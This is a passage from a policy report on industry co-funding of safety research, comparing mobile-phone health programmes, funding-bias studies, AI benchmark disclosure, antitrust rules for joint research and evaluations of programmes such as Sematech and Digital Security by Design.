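The American programme, later called Wireless Technology Research, began in 1993, soon after a man claimed on national television that a phone had caused his wife's fatal tumour. The industry's trade association committed about $25 million and chose George Carlo, an epidemiologist, to run the research. The programme had some protection from its sponsors, since companies paid into a trust and Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis organised outside peer review. But it had no public sponsor, and Carlo managed it, commissioned studies and explained the results to the public.

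This arrangement broke down when the results came in. One of the programme's studies, *Handheld Cellular Telephone Use and Risk of Brain Cancer* (Muscat and colleagues, 2000), compared 469 brain cancer patients with 422 people without the disease and found no overall link with phone use. Laboratory work had found signs of genetic damage in blood cells at high exposures. In 1999 Carlo wrote to company leaders that the research raised serious questions about safety, and accused the industry of not doing enough. The trade association rejected his interpretation, so the public had to choose between the industry's view and that of a man the industry had paid for six years. In 2000 the association agreed to fund follow-up research, with the Food and Drug Administration, a government regulator, overseeing the science.

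The British programme grew out of a government inquiry, whose report, *Mobile Phones and Health* (Independent Expert Group on Mobile Phones, 2000), called for research under a demonstrably independent panel. It suggested that industry and government might each pay half, with the companies' share coming from voluntary payments or a levy. The Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme began the next year and eventually received about £13.6 million from government and industry. A committee made up mostly of senior academics chose and supervised the projects, while the Department of Health held the money and signed the contracts.

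One of its larger projects, *Mobile Phone Base Stations and Early Childhood Cancers* (Elliott and colleagues, 2010), compared 1,397 young children who had cancer with 5,588 who did not. Mothers who had lived near phone masts during pregnancy were no more likely to have a child with cancer. In its final report in 2014, the committee said the programme had found no evidence that mobile phones harmed health, but supported more research on long-term use.

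| | Wireless Technology Research | Britain's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Industry | Government and industry |
| Who held the money | A trust | The Department of Health |
| Who chose the projects | Carlo's organisation, with outside peer review | A committee of mostly academic experts |
| Who interpreted the results | Carlo, whom the industry disputed | The same committee |

The British design looks better, mainly because a committee with no financial stake could interpret the results. But the committee never had to give its sponsors bad news, which would have been the hardest test of the design. If the childhood cancer study had found a danger, the companies might have attacked the committee as fiercely as the American industry attacked Carlo. Unlike HEI, the British programme also used the same committee to choose studies and judge their results.

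### Measuring the effect of funding

Huss and colleagues (2007), in *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects of Mobile Phone Use*, tested whether studies of mobile phones reach different results when companies pay for them. They collected 59 experiments that exposed volunteers to radio waves under controlled conditions, and counted how many reported at least one statistically significant effect, for example on brain activity or reaction times.

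| Source of funding | Experiments | Reported an effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry only | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Public bodies or charities | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| Mixed, including industry | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Not stated | 22 | 17 | 77% |

Four of the industry-funded experiments reported an effect and eight did not, which gives odds of 0.5. Of those funded by public bodies and charities, nine reported an effect and two did not, which gives odds of 4.5. The odds ratio is 0.11, so the odds of reporting an effect were about one-ninth as high with industry funding. The estimate is very uncertain because there were so few experiments. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.78, so the true difference could be quite small or even larger than estimated.

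Huss and colleagues found much the same after they adjusted for the quality of the experiments and the number of outcomes each one measured. The number matters because measuring more outcomes makes a chance finding more likely. If radio waves had no effect, an experiment with ten independent outcomes would still have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Industry-funded experiments measured the most outcomes, so chance alone should have given them more positive results, not fewer.

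This does not show that the industry was hiding a danger. A change in brain activity may be harmless, and publicly funded researchers may have left experiments that found no effect unpublished because journals prefer positive results. Either group, or both, could have been biased. A 2010 update added 75 studies and found that industry-funded ones were still the least likely to report effects, although by then fewer studies of any kind did so.

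The experiments with mixed funding are the most relevant to joint programmes, and their results were much closer to those of public bodies than to those of industry. This is encouraging, but there were only 14 such experiments, and Huss and colleagues did not establish which had a firewall. The difference could therefore have come from the public money, the rules or the kind of researcher who attracts both.

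Medicine offers far more data. In the Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that had compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of 100 industry studies would. The equivalent ratio for mobile phones is 0.41, because 33% of industry's experiments found an effect, compared with 82% of publicly funded ones. The measured effect of sponsorship was smaller in medicine, but the estimate is much more reliable. The reviewers had too little data to tell whether sponsorship made a difference to findings on harmful side effects.

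Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. This suggests that some of the influence comes when researchers decide how to describe what they found. HEI's separate commentary could help correct this, but a rule that only covered the choice of projects would not.

Lundh and colleagues found little sign that worse science by companies explains the difference. Industry studies did about as well as others on most standard measures of quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. Companies may instead get better results by comparing their drug with a weak rival or with too low a dose of a good one. There may also be honest reasons for better results, since a company is unlikely to pay for a large trial of a drug that it expects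 to fail. The reviewers could not fully separate these explanations, so the 27% difference is probably too high an estimate of bias alone.

### What is known about AI research

There seems to be no comparable study of whether AI safety researchers reach different results when AI companies pay them. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly shows how much influence companies could have.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. Other researchers cited industry-funded papers more than the rest, and these papers increasingly cited other industry-funded work. The higher citation rate could mean that companies fund better research, or that papers backed by more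 computing power attract more attention, but it doesn't show whether the results are right.

Disclosure is a more immediate problem. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that about half of the social media studies in leading journals had authors with ties to the industry, such as past funding or employment, and that most of these ties were not disclosed. Some of the same companies also work on AI, although the paper is not about AI. Huss and colleagues needed to know who had funded the experiments to make their comparison, but the funding source was not disclosed for 22 of the 59.

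AI has already had one prominent case of late disclosure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. It did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the work until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score for its o3 model. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and answers, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this. Epoch admitted in January 2025 that it should have been more open. OpenAI had reported a score of about 25%, but Epoch's own test of the released model in April 2025 gave about 10%. OpenAI may have used more computing power, a different version of the model or a different set of problems, so the gap is not evidence of cheating. But results from an outside tester that OpenAI had not paid, using questions OpenAI had never seen, would have raised much less suspicion.

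Companies can also affect a result by choosing which tests become public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking based on people's votes for the better of two answers. Some companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis, and several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a rival AI company. HEI's requirement to report every analysis would prevent companies from publishing only their best score, whoever paid for the test.

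### Ways around a firewall

Some critics doubt that rules of this kind can ever be enough. One example that supports them is the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three American cigarette companies founded in 1988. A board of scientific advisers reviewed proposals, much as HEI's committees do, but tobacco executives could also approve "special-reviewed" projects without the advisers' review. In *Industry-Funded Research and Conflict of Interest*, Barnes and Bero (1996) found that these projects were more likely to support the industry's position than those the advisers had reviewed. The advisers' work made the whole centre look respectable, including the research they had never seen. These rules therefore have to cover all the research that carries a programme's name.

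A joint programme with a firewall can add good studies to a field, but it cannot stop its sponsors from funding other research outside the programme. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) used a mathematical model to show that a company can bias a whole field without corrupting any scientist, by giving more money to researchers whose methods already tend to produce the results it likes. As an invented example, suppose that a product is dangerous, and that one method detects the danger in 80% of studies and another in 30%. If researchers carry out ten studies with each method, 11 of the 20 will find the danger. If a company then pays for 20 more studies with the weaker method, 17 of the 40 will find it. Most of the published studies now suggest that the product is safe, although every researcher was honest.

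Jonathan Marks, a bioethicist, makes a broader objection in *The Perils of Partnership* (2019). He argues that partnerships with industry create gratitude and shared purpose, which make public bodies less willing to criticise companies even when nobody asks them for a favour. On this view, working with vehicle makers could compromise the EPA, however carefully HEI chose its studies. The low-exposure research and the Six Cities reanalysis suggest that HEI itself did not become timid. But they cannot show which regulations the EPA might have considered if it had not worked with the vehicle makers, so Marks's objection is harder to test than the other two.

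Even with a good firewall, sponsors can influence which questions are studied, as the sugar industry did with research on tooth decay, and they can stop paying. HEI's sponsors decide every five years whether to renew their support, so its staff know they could lose their jobs after a run of unwelcome findings. The body that maintains the firewall can also shut down for other reasons, as the AI Safety Fund's outside administrator did. A compulsory levy would stop companies from withdrawing their money, but it would not have protected HEI from its largest recent loss, which was of government funding.

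## Rules on accounts, competition law, ownership and secrecy

The Health Effects Institute publishes one set of accounts for all its money, public and private, because it is a single organisation with its own board. Many joint programmes have no such organisation. Each funder keeps its own budget and accounts for its share to different people, and there may be nobody who has to account for the whole programme.

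### Who answers for the money

If a study in the Alignment Project fails, a member of Parliament may want to know why. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, whose most senior official must answer to the Commons Public Accounts Committee for the department's spending. The National Audit Office, which audits government for Parliament, can also follow public grants to the universities that spend them. But if OpenAI funded the study, the official could reasonably reply that taxpayers had lost nothing.

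OpenAI's directors answer to its shareholders, who are unlikely to ask about the company's $7.5 million contribution because it was only about 0.04% of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. Auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and a common rule of thumb puts that threshold at around 0.5% of revenue. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, the threshold would be $65 million, almost nine times the contribution.

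| Who pays or spends | Who can hold them to account | What they would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Government department | Parliament and the public auditor | Did the department spend public money lawfully and well? |
| Company | Its board and shareholders | Did the gift serve the company? |
| Charitable foundation | Its trustees and the charity regulator | Did the money go to a charitable purpose? |
| University | Each funder separately | Did it keep to the terms of this grant? |

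None of these people has to ask whether the £27 million as a whole was well spent.

In the United States, a university or non-profit that spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year needs an outside audit of its full accounts. The auditor also checks whether the recipient kept to the terms of its federal grants, but not whether it kept its promises to private donors.

Contributions in kind are harder to audit than cash. In Clean Sky 2, an aviation partnership that the EU set up in 2014, companies could count some of their own related research towards their promised contributions. Outside auditors chosen by the companies certified the costs, and the regulation barred EU bodies from auditing them. The public therefore had to trust the companies' figures for a large part of the private contribution.

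A common pot makes accounting simpler, since one body receives everything and can report on it. A levy does too, because officials collect the money and answer to Parliament for all of it. Funders who prefer a shared pipeline could still agree to publish one yearly account listing each contribution and the projects it paid for, and open it to the public auditor. Some companies would object, but they would lose little if they had delivered what they pledged.

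### Why joint research can break competition law

Under competition law, rivals should decide separately how much to invest and what to develop. In a joint research fund they make some of these decisions together, and they might agree to do less. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American car makers and their trade association of doing this. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to share research and patents on devices for cleaner exhausts. The government alleged that they used the agreement to delay these devices, so that no company could get ahead and force the others to follow. The defendants settled the case that year without admitting guilt.

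American courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means a plaintiff doesn't have to prove they harmed competition. For most others, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Companies that pool research money want to be sure that courts would judge their agreement under the rule of reason.

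The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Congress passed the first version in 1984, and American chipmakers soon relied on it for their research consortium, Sematech. Under the Act, courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason. The members can also notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, naming themselves and describing the venture's aims. If someone later sues over conduct the notice covered and wins, the members owe the actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount.

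Suppose a court finds that a research fund cost customers $50 million. Without the notice, the members would owe $150 million, and any one of them could have to pay it all, even one that had put only $3 million into the fund. With the notice, they would owe $50 million plus interest and legal costs. That is still a serious risk for a small company, but customers' lawyers have much less reason to sue.

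Holland & Knight called the Act's protection "partial". Members lose it if they exchange price or cost information that the research doesn't require, or if they restrict each other's research outside the joint project, except where necessary to protect confidential information that members have contributed. The Act would probably protect a fund for testing AI models, but probably not an agreement among the fund's members to train no larger models until the tests were finished.

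EU treaties prohibit agreements that restrict competition, but a 2023 regulation exempts research agreements that meet certain conditions. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) quotes the reasoning behind the regulation, which is that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets.

| | United States | European Union |
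|---|---|---|
| What companies have to do | Nothing for the rule of reason; notify the authorities to limit damages | Meet the conditions; they need not notify anyone |
| Size limit | None | Competitors may together hold up to 25% of the relevant market |
| What they gain | A case-by-case assessment and lower damages | Exemption from the ban |
| Access to results | Left to the members | All members must have full access, though universities may accept research use only |
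| What falls outside | Most limits on members' other research | Limits on members' research in unrelated fields or after the project ends, and most limits on output |

Several leading AI developers would probably have a combined share of more than 25% of any market for advanced models. Exceeding that share would not in itself make their agreement illegal, but they would have to assess it under the general rules, with less certainty about the outcome.

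### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the plaintiffs wanted to represent all paying subscribers in the country. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies had agreed to slow AI development, which would give subscribers less for their money. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the leaders of the other three companies had publicly supported it the same day.

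The plaintiffs argued in their complaint that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They did not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The plaintiffs will have to prove that an agreement existed. Four executives can praise the same idea in public without having promised each other anything. Private meetings might be better evidence. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said three days before the suit that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. If those talks covered only testing methods and threats, they would do little to help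 the plaintiffs' case.

If the court did find an agreement to slow down, the companies' good intentions might not protect them. Holland & Knight warned that a safety justification was unlikely to protect an agreement whose only purpose was to restrict output. The firm said a court would take a very different view of companies that invest together in safety research but set their own development timetables.

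The suit is therefore a poor reason for companies to stay out of research funds. A slowdown takes something away from customers, whereas a research fund usually adds work that nobody would have paid for alone. But a fund's members would be coordinating their products as well as their research if they agreed to release no new models until its researchers had reported, or if they compared launch dates at its meetings. Funds can reduce this danger by having an outside administrator run the meetings and by keeping members' commercial plans out of them.

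### Exemption or guidance

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI thought the companies didn't need one, and most officials and experts who commented agreed. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

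In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition experts whether an agreement among AI companies to slow or coordinate new capabilities should get special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One said industries had long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, saying the main developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep it safe. The question was about slowing AI development, so an expert who opposed an exemption might not object to a joint research fund.

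Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would be likely to challenge a plan they have described. Such a letter would give a research fund's members some reassurance, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing, as the September plaintiffs did. Courts may find the authorities' view persuasive, but they are not bound by it. Notifying the authorities under the 1984 Act would protect members better against private claims, because the Act then limits the damages.

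In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said companies could generally share technical details of cyber threats. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal from them. Neither deals with pooled research money, to which the 1984 Act is more relevant.

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. A research fund could also disadvantage smaller companies like his if the largest developers paid for better safety methods and kept them to themselves.

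### Who owns the results

Funders can publish results openly, license them only to members or let the researchers own them. The choice affects who will pay and who will benefit.

In the earlier example, a method costs $30 million to develop, saves each of five companies $4 million and gives the public $20 million of benefit. If the method is published openly, a company can use it without helping to fund it. If only members may use it, a company that stays out avoids a $3 million fee but gives up $4 million of savings, so it has a reason to join.

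But suppose two companies stay out, perhaps because they distrust the others. If the public benefit is proportional to the number of companies using the method, it falls from $20 million to $12 million. The three members save another $12 million, so the method is worth $24 million, less than it cost. Open publication would still provide the full $40 million in benefits, although the government would have to pay $21 million instead of $15 million. The extra spending is usually justified for safety research, because an accident at any company can harm outsiders.

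As a compromise, members could get the results six months or a year before everyone else, which is an advantage in a fast-moving industry. Competitors would go without a better safeguard during that time. Funders could reasonably accept this delay for a tool that makes testing cheaper, but hardly for a warning about a dangerous fault.

Researcher-owned patents give universities a reason to develop a discovery further. Since 1980, American universities have generally been able to own inventions from federally funded research, while the government keeps a free licence for its own use. The Alignment Project has a broader free licence, which it can pass on to others. Without such a licence, a university or start-up that held a patent could stop developers from using a safer method unless they paid. Volvo avoided this problem by letting other car makers use its patented three-point seat belt for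 free.

Patents probably matter less in AI than they did for seat belts. Many safety methods are mathematics or software, which can be hard to patent, and an inventor has to describe the method publicly to get a patent. AI companies often protect their work by keeping it secret instead. A licence to use a published method may also be worth little to researchers who can't get the model or data needed to apply it.

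### When findings stay secret

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Both now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

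The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, had already asked, but not ordered, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research. It wanted the work to continue only in small, defined teams that coordinated closely with it, according to heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The companies did not mention a pause in their statement, though they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks.

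So the companies decided whether to look for weaknesses and whom to tell, and the government influenced what the public learned. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but independent cryptographers cannot check how serious it is without the details.

Anthropic had been more open a few days earlier about a different discovery in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. It privately showed its results to several cryptographers in November and published them on 30 November. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of respected cryptographers, examined the proposed attack and found that it would take more computation than known attacks. Anthropic could publish because the attack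 posed no practical danger, but the findings that most need independent review are often the riskiest to release.

The NSA also has conflicting interests when it judges what should stay secret. It protects American networks but breaks foreign codes, so it may gain from an unrepaired weakness. Researchers have worried about this for decades. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told the cryptographer Leonard Adleman that the NSA wanted to fund part of a project he had proposed to the foundation. Adleman objected because he feared the agency would classify his results. There is no sign that the NSA wants to leave the latest weaknesses unrepaired. On 2 December it urged agencies with national security systems to upgrade, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

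*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepted the need for careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued that codes earn trust by surviving repeated attacks, and that discoveries cannot be confined to one country or a handful of companies. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

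Suppose, hypothetically, that a hostile state will find a weakness in 18 months and that replacing the vulnerable systems takes 12. If an American company finds the weakness now and warns the government, the systems will be replaced six months before an attack is possible. If the company first pauses its research for nine months, they will be replaced three months too late. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which makes it more plausible that others will too.

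Goldwasser's argument is weaker if a hostile state is more likely to steal a discovery than to make it. A company that finds an attack has something worth stealing, and adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Smaller teams would reduce the risk of theft, so the argument is stronger against a long pause than against the NSA's request to limit who does the work.

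A joint fund could face the same dispute over an outside researcher's results. The AI Safety Fund told its grantees to publish unless this would cause harm, but someone has to judge the harm, and a sponsor may be tempted to call any embarrassing result harmful. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, limits such discretion by normally giving the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. Replacing cryptography across the internet would take far longer than 90 days, but a fund could set a longer deadline and require an independent panel to approve any extension. OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date for publishing their methods.

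## What evaluations show about effectiveness

A joint programme can pay mostly for research that companies would have done anyway, even if it publishes full accounts, obeys competition law and stays independent of its sponsors. To judge whether a programme worked, an evaluator has to find out how much research it added, whether that research produced anything useful, and whether anyone used the results. Funders often report something easier to count, such as total spending by government and industry.

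### Counting only the additional research

Suppose the government puts £10 million into a research programme and companies add another £10 million. The companies had already planned to spend £6 million of their share on the same work.

| | Recorded spending | Would have happened anyway | Additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | £10 million | £0 | £10 million |
| Companies | £10 million | £6 million | £4 million |
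| Total | £20 million | £6 million | £14 million |

The programme added £14 million of research, or £1.40 for each public pound. Under the simple model of matching, in which every private pound is new, it would have added £20 million, or £2 for each public pound.

Even £14 million could overstate the new spending. If the companies also cut £3 million from other safety projects because their staff were busy with this one, only £11 million is new. And if the ministry took half of its £10 million from another safety programme, the figure falls to £6 million.

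Nobody can observe what the companies would otherwise have spent. If that amount could be anywhere from £3 million to £9 million, the programme added between £11 million and £17 million. To narrow the range, evaluators look for a comparison group, such as companies that did not join or applicants that narrowly missed a grant.

Additional spending is a measure of effort and doesn't show whether the research succeeded. Suppose the £14 million produces seven new safety methods and developers adopt two of them. Each adopted method would have cost £7 million in additional research spending, including £5 million of public money. Some useful projects also add very little to spending. The Six Cities reanalysis, for example, was valuable because it made existing results more credible.

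### Whether companies spend more or less

In 1987, fourteen American chipmakers that were losing ground to Japanese rivals formed a research consortium, Sematech. The Defense Department paid almost half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. Each member contributed 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favoured large companies, since one with sales of $50 million paid 2% and one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Members could still do any research they liked on their own.

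Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of what the consortium did. Companies might have used it to commit themselves to research that would benefit the whole industry but that each would rather have left to others. In that case, members would have spent up to $100 million a year more. Or they might have used it to share work that each had been doing separately, and so spent less.

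Irwin and Klenow studied the accounts of 71 American semiconductor companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of Sematech's fourteen original members. From 1988, average research spending rose from 10.5% to 11.4% of sales among members, and from 7.4% to 11.3% among the other companies. New companies entering the industry could explain part of the difference between these increases. After adjusting for each company's usual spending, its age and trends across the industry, they estimated that membership reduced research spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points.

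To estimate the effect in dollars, they assumed that membership lowered research spending as a share of sales by 1.4 percentage points. In 1991 the six members in their data had sales of $20.7 billion and spent $2.2 billion on research, including their payments to Sematech. On that assumption, they would have spent about $2.5 billion without the consortium, or roughly $300 million more. Even after adding the government's $100 million, total research fell by about $200 million, so additionality was negative. This estimate is rough because the $300 million covers only those six members, while the subsidy went to all members.

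Lower spending was not necessarily a failure. If fourteen companies each spend $5 million testing the same machine, they can save $65 million and learn just as much by paying for one test together. Irwin and Klenow considered such savings efficient but thought they did not justify a subsidy, since companies should be willing to pay for cooperation that saves them money. They saw a better case for public money where knowledge spreads to other companies. In *Sematech* (1996), a shorter paper, they estimated that most knowledge about making chips stays inside a company but a significant part spreads. In 1994 Sematech announced that it would give up its federal subsidy after 1997, although the government may have been about to end it anyway.

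The main weakness of the estimate is that companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other companies in ways their accounts do not show. The estimate also compares members with outsiders, so if Sematech led outsiders to spend more, members would appear to have cut back even if they had not. A later review, *SEMATECH Revisited*, called the effect small and only marginally significant. That seems a little harsh, because seven of the eight main estimates were more than twice their standard errors, the usual test of statistical significance. But when Irwin and Klenow asked the members directly, only five replied. Three said membership had not changed their research budgets, and two said it had let them spend less.

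There is even less evidence about useful results. Irwin and Klenow called their findings on productivity uninformative. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year, but other members were less satisfied. Three had left by early 1993, and all three questioned Sematech's move from developing production methods to funding equipment makers. American chipmakers did recover in these years, though a weaker dollar and a trade agreement with Japan may explain most of the recovery.

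Research on defence spending reaches the opposite conclusion. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) uses data on industries in OECD countries and on individual French companies to test whether private research rises after governments spend more. A simple comparison could be misleading because governments may favour industries that are already growing. The study therefore uses predicted changes in defence research, which should depend more on military needs than on an industry's commercial prospects.

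Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led, on average, to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research. Economists call this crowding in. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries, and the extra private research made companies more productive.

The amount of money these percentages represent depends on how much the government and companies already spend. If the government spends £10 million on research in an industry where companies spend £100 million, a 10% public increase costs £1 million and brings in about £5.5 million from companies. If companies had been spending only £10 million, the same £1 million would bring in £550,000. This calculation is hard to do for AI safety because the leading companies publish so little about what they spend on it.

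Both studies could be right. Sematech's members shared work that they already did separately, whereas a defence contract can pay for new work and lead to large orders. An AI safety fund could have either effect. Companies might sensibly cut their own budgets if the fund paid for tests that every developer needs, but they would have little to cut if it paid for theory that no company had started. Safety research seldom leads to a government order, so it would be risky to expect the fund to increase companies' own research spending as much as defence contracts do.

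### Open topics at the US Air Force

The strongest comparison comes from a US Air Force programme for small companies. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studies what happened to winners and losers after the Air Force added open competitions in 2018, in which companies can propose anything they think it could use. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force specifies the technology it wants, such as a way to measure the health of high-impedance resistive materials.

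Several officials score each proposal independently, and the programme funds the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. A company just above the cut-off is usually much like one just below it, so if their fortunes later differ, the grant is probably the reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Howell and colleagues used it to study 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won a grant from the programme.

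| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open grant |
|---|---|
| A military contract outside the small-business programme | 11.4 percentage points more likely |
| Venture capital | About 12 points more likely |
| A patent | 8.9 points more likely |
| A highly original patent | 7 points more likely |

Conventional grants had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, even though they were worth about $150,000 each, compared with $50,000 for open grants. Winning a conventional grant did seem to make a company more likely to win another from the same programme, which policymakers regarded as a fault.

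A hundred open grants cost about $5 million and led about 11 more companies to win military contracts, or roughly $440,000 for each extra company. Larger follow-up grants would add to this cost. The reported p-value of 0.019 implies a range of about 2 to 21 extra companies, so each could have cost from about $240,000 to $2.5 million.

Howell and colleagues found little sign that the difference came from the applicants instead of the rules, although open competitions attracted younger companies and more from places like Silicon Valley. Their results changed little when they adjusted for companies' age, size and technology. Conventional competitions with looser topics, which drew more varied proposals, led to more patents than those with narrow topics. Among 507 companies that had entered a conventional competition before an open one, winning an open grant still raised the chance of a military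 contract by about 15 percentage points. The effect on venture capital was no longer statistically significant in this group after the same adjustments.

A later contract is only a rough sign of adoption, because it may not involve the technology the grant paid for. The researchers also had ties to the programme's sponsor. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid Defense Department employee in order to do the research. Still, their findings on the conventional competitions were unflattering to the Air Force.

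Congress has since required every part of the Defense Department to hold open competitions. The study also supports leaving room in AI safety programmes for proposals that funders did not expect, but the effects may be smaller there. A start-up can show investors that the Air Force might buy its product, whereas a team that proves a theorem about supervising AI has no such customer. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, suggests that open competitions may work best for modular technologies with civilian uses. Software for testing AI models might fit that description better than theory does.

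### Digital Security by Design

Britain's Digital Security by Design programme began in 2019 with £70 million of public money and at least £117 million expected from industry. It aimed to change how processors handle memory. Memory errors account for about 70% of reported software vulnerabilities. Programs use pointers to locate data in memory, and attackers can exploit mistakes in how a program uses them. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had designed a system, CHERI, in which the hardware limits the memory each pointer can reach.

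No company had a good reason to fix this alone. Chipmakers would not build a processor that no software could use, programmers would not write software for a processor that did not exist, and few customers asked for either.

UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), by the consultancy RSM, found that the programme's funded projects led to 209 publications and to 54 master's and doctoral degrees, against a target of 30 degrees. The chip designer Arm also delivered a working test board. Other parts of government added £30 million. Companies invested more than £238 million, about twice the target, but this total combines very different kinds of spending.

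| Type of private investment | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged | £4.4 million | Companies' promised share of projects that received grants |
| Accompanying | £102 million | Extra spending on those projects, mostly by Arm |
| Aligned | £132 million | Spending on related technology outside the funded projects, by companies such as Google and Microsoft |

Aligned spending is supposed to count only if the programme prompted it, but RSM had no comparison group to test this. Excluding aligned spending, private investment was about £106 million, which is below the target. Some companies did not disclose their spending, which may have lowered the total.

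RSM and UKRI agreed early on that a comparison group was not feasible because there were few projects and nothing similar elsewhere. RSM instead used documents and interviews to trace how the programme could have led to each result. In the final round, it interviewed 25 people. Of these, 21 had received awards from the programme, so they knew the work well but also had reason to speak favourably of it.

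This method can show that a programme contributed to a result, but not how much would have happened without it. Some of the work would probably have happened anyway, because DARPA had supported the Cambridge team since 2010 and Arm had worked with it since 2014. If companies would have spent 60% of their £238 million without the programme, as in the invented example, the programme led them to spend about £95 million more. The real percentage could be much higher or lower.

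Adoption was slower than research. When RSM finished its report in July 2025, no product with CHERI was on sale, so the technology had not yet prevented any attacks. UKRI had expected Arm to include CHERI in a standard design that phone makers would adopt. That had become unlikely in the medium term because too much existing software would need changing.

Microsoft opened a more modest route by adapting CHERI for small, cheap processors, work that the programme had not directly funded. The programme then paid for test boards for the new type of processor, and three companies planned to sell processors. The managers' freedom to change course was probably as important as the original plan. Even so, if companies spent the further £190 million they forecast, their investment would reach about £429 million, well short of the £800 million target for 2027.

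### The AI Cyber Challenge

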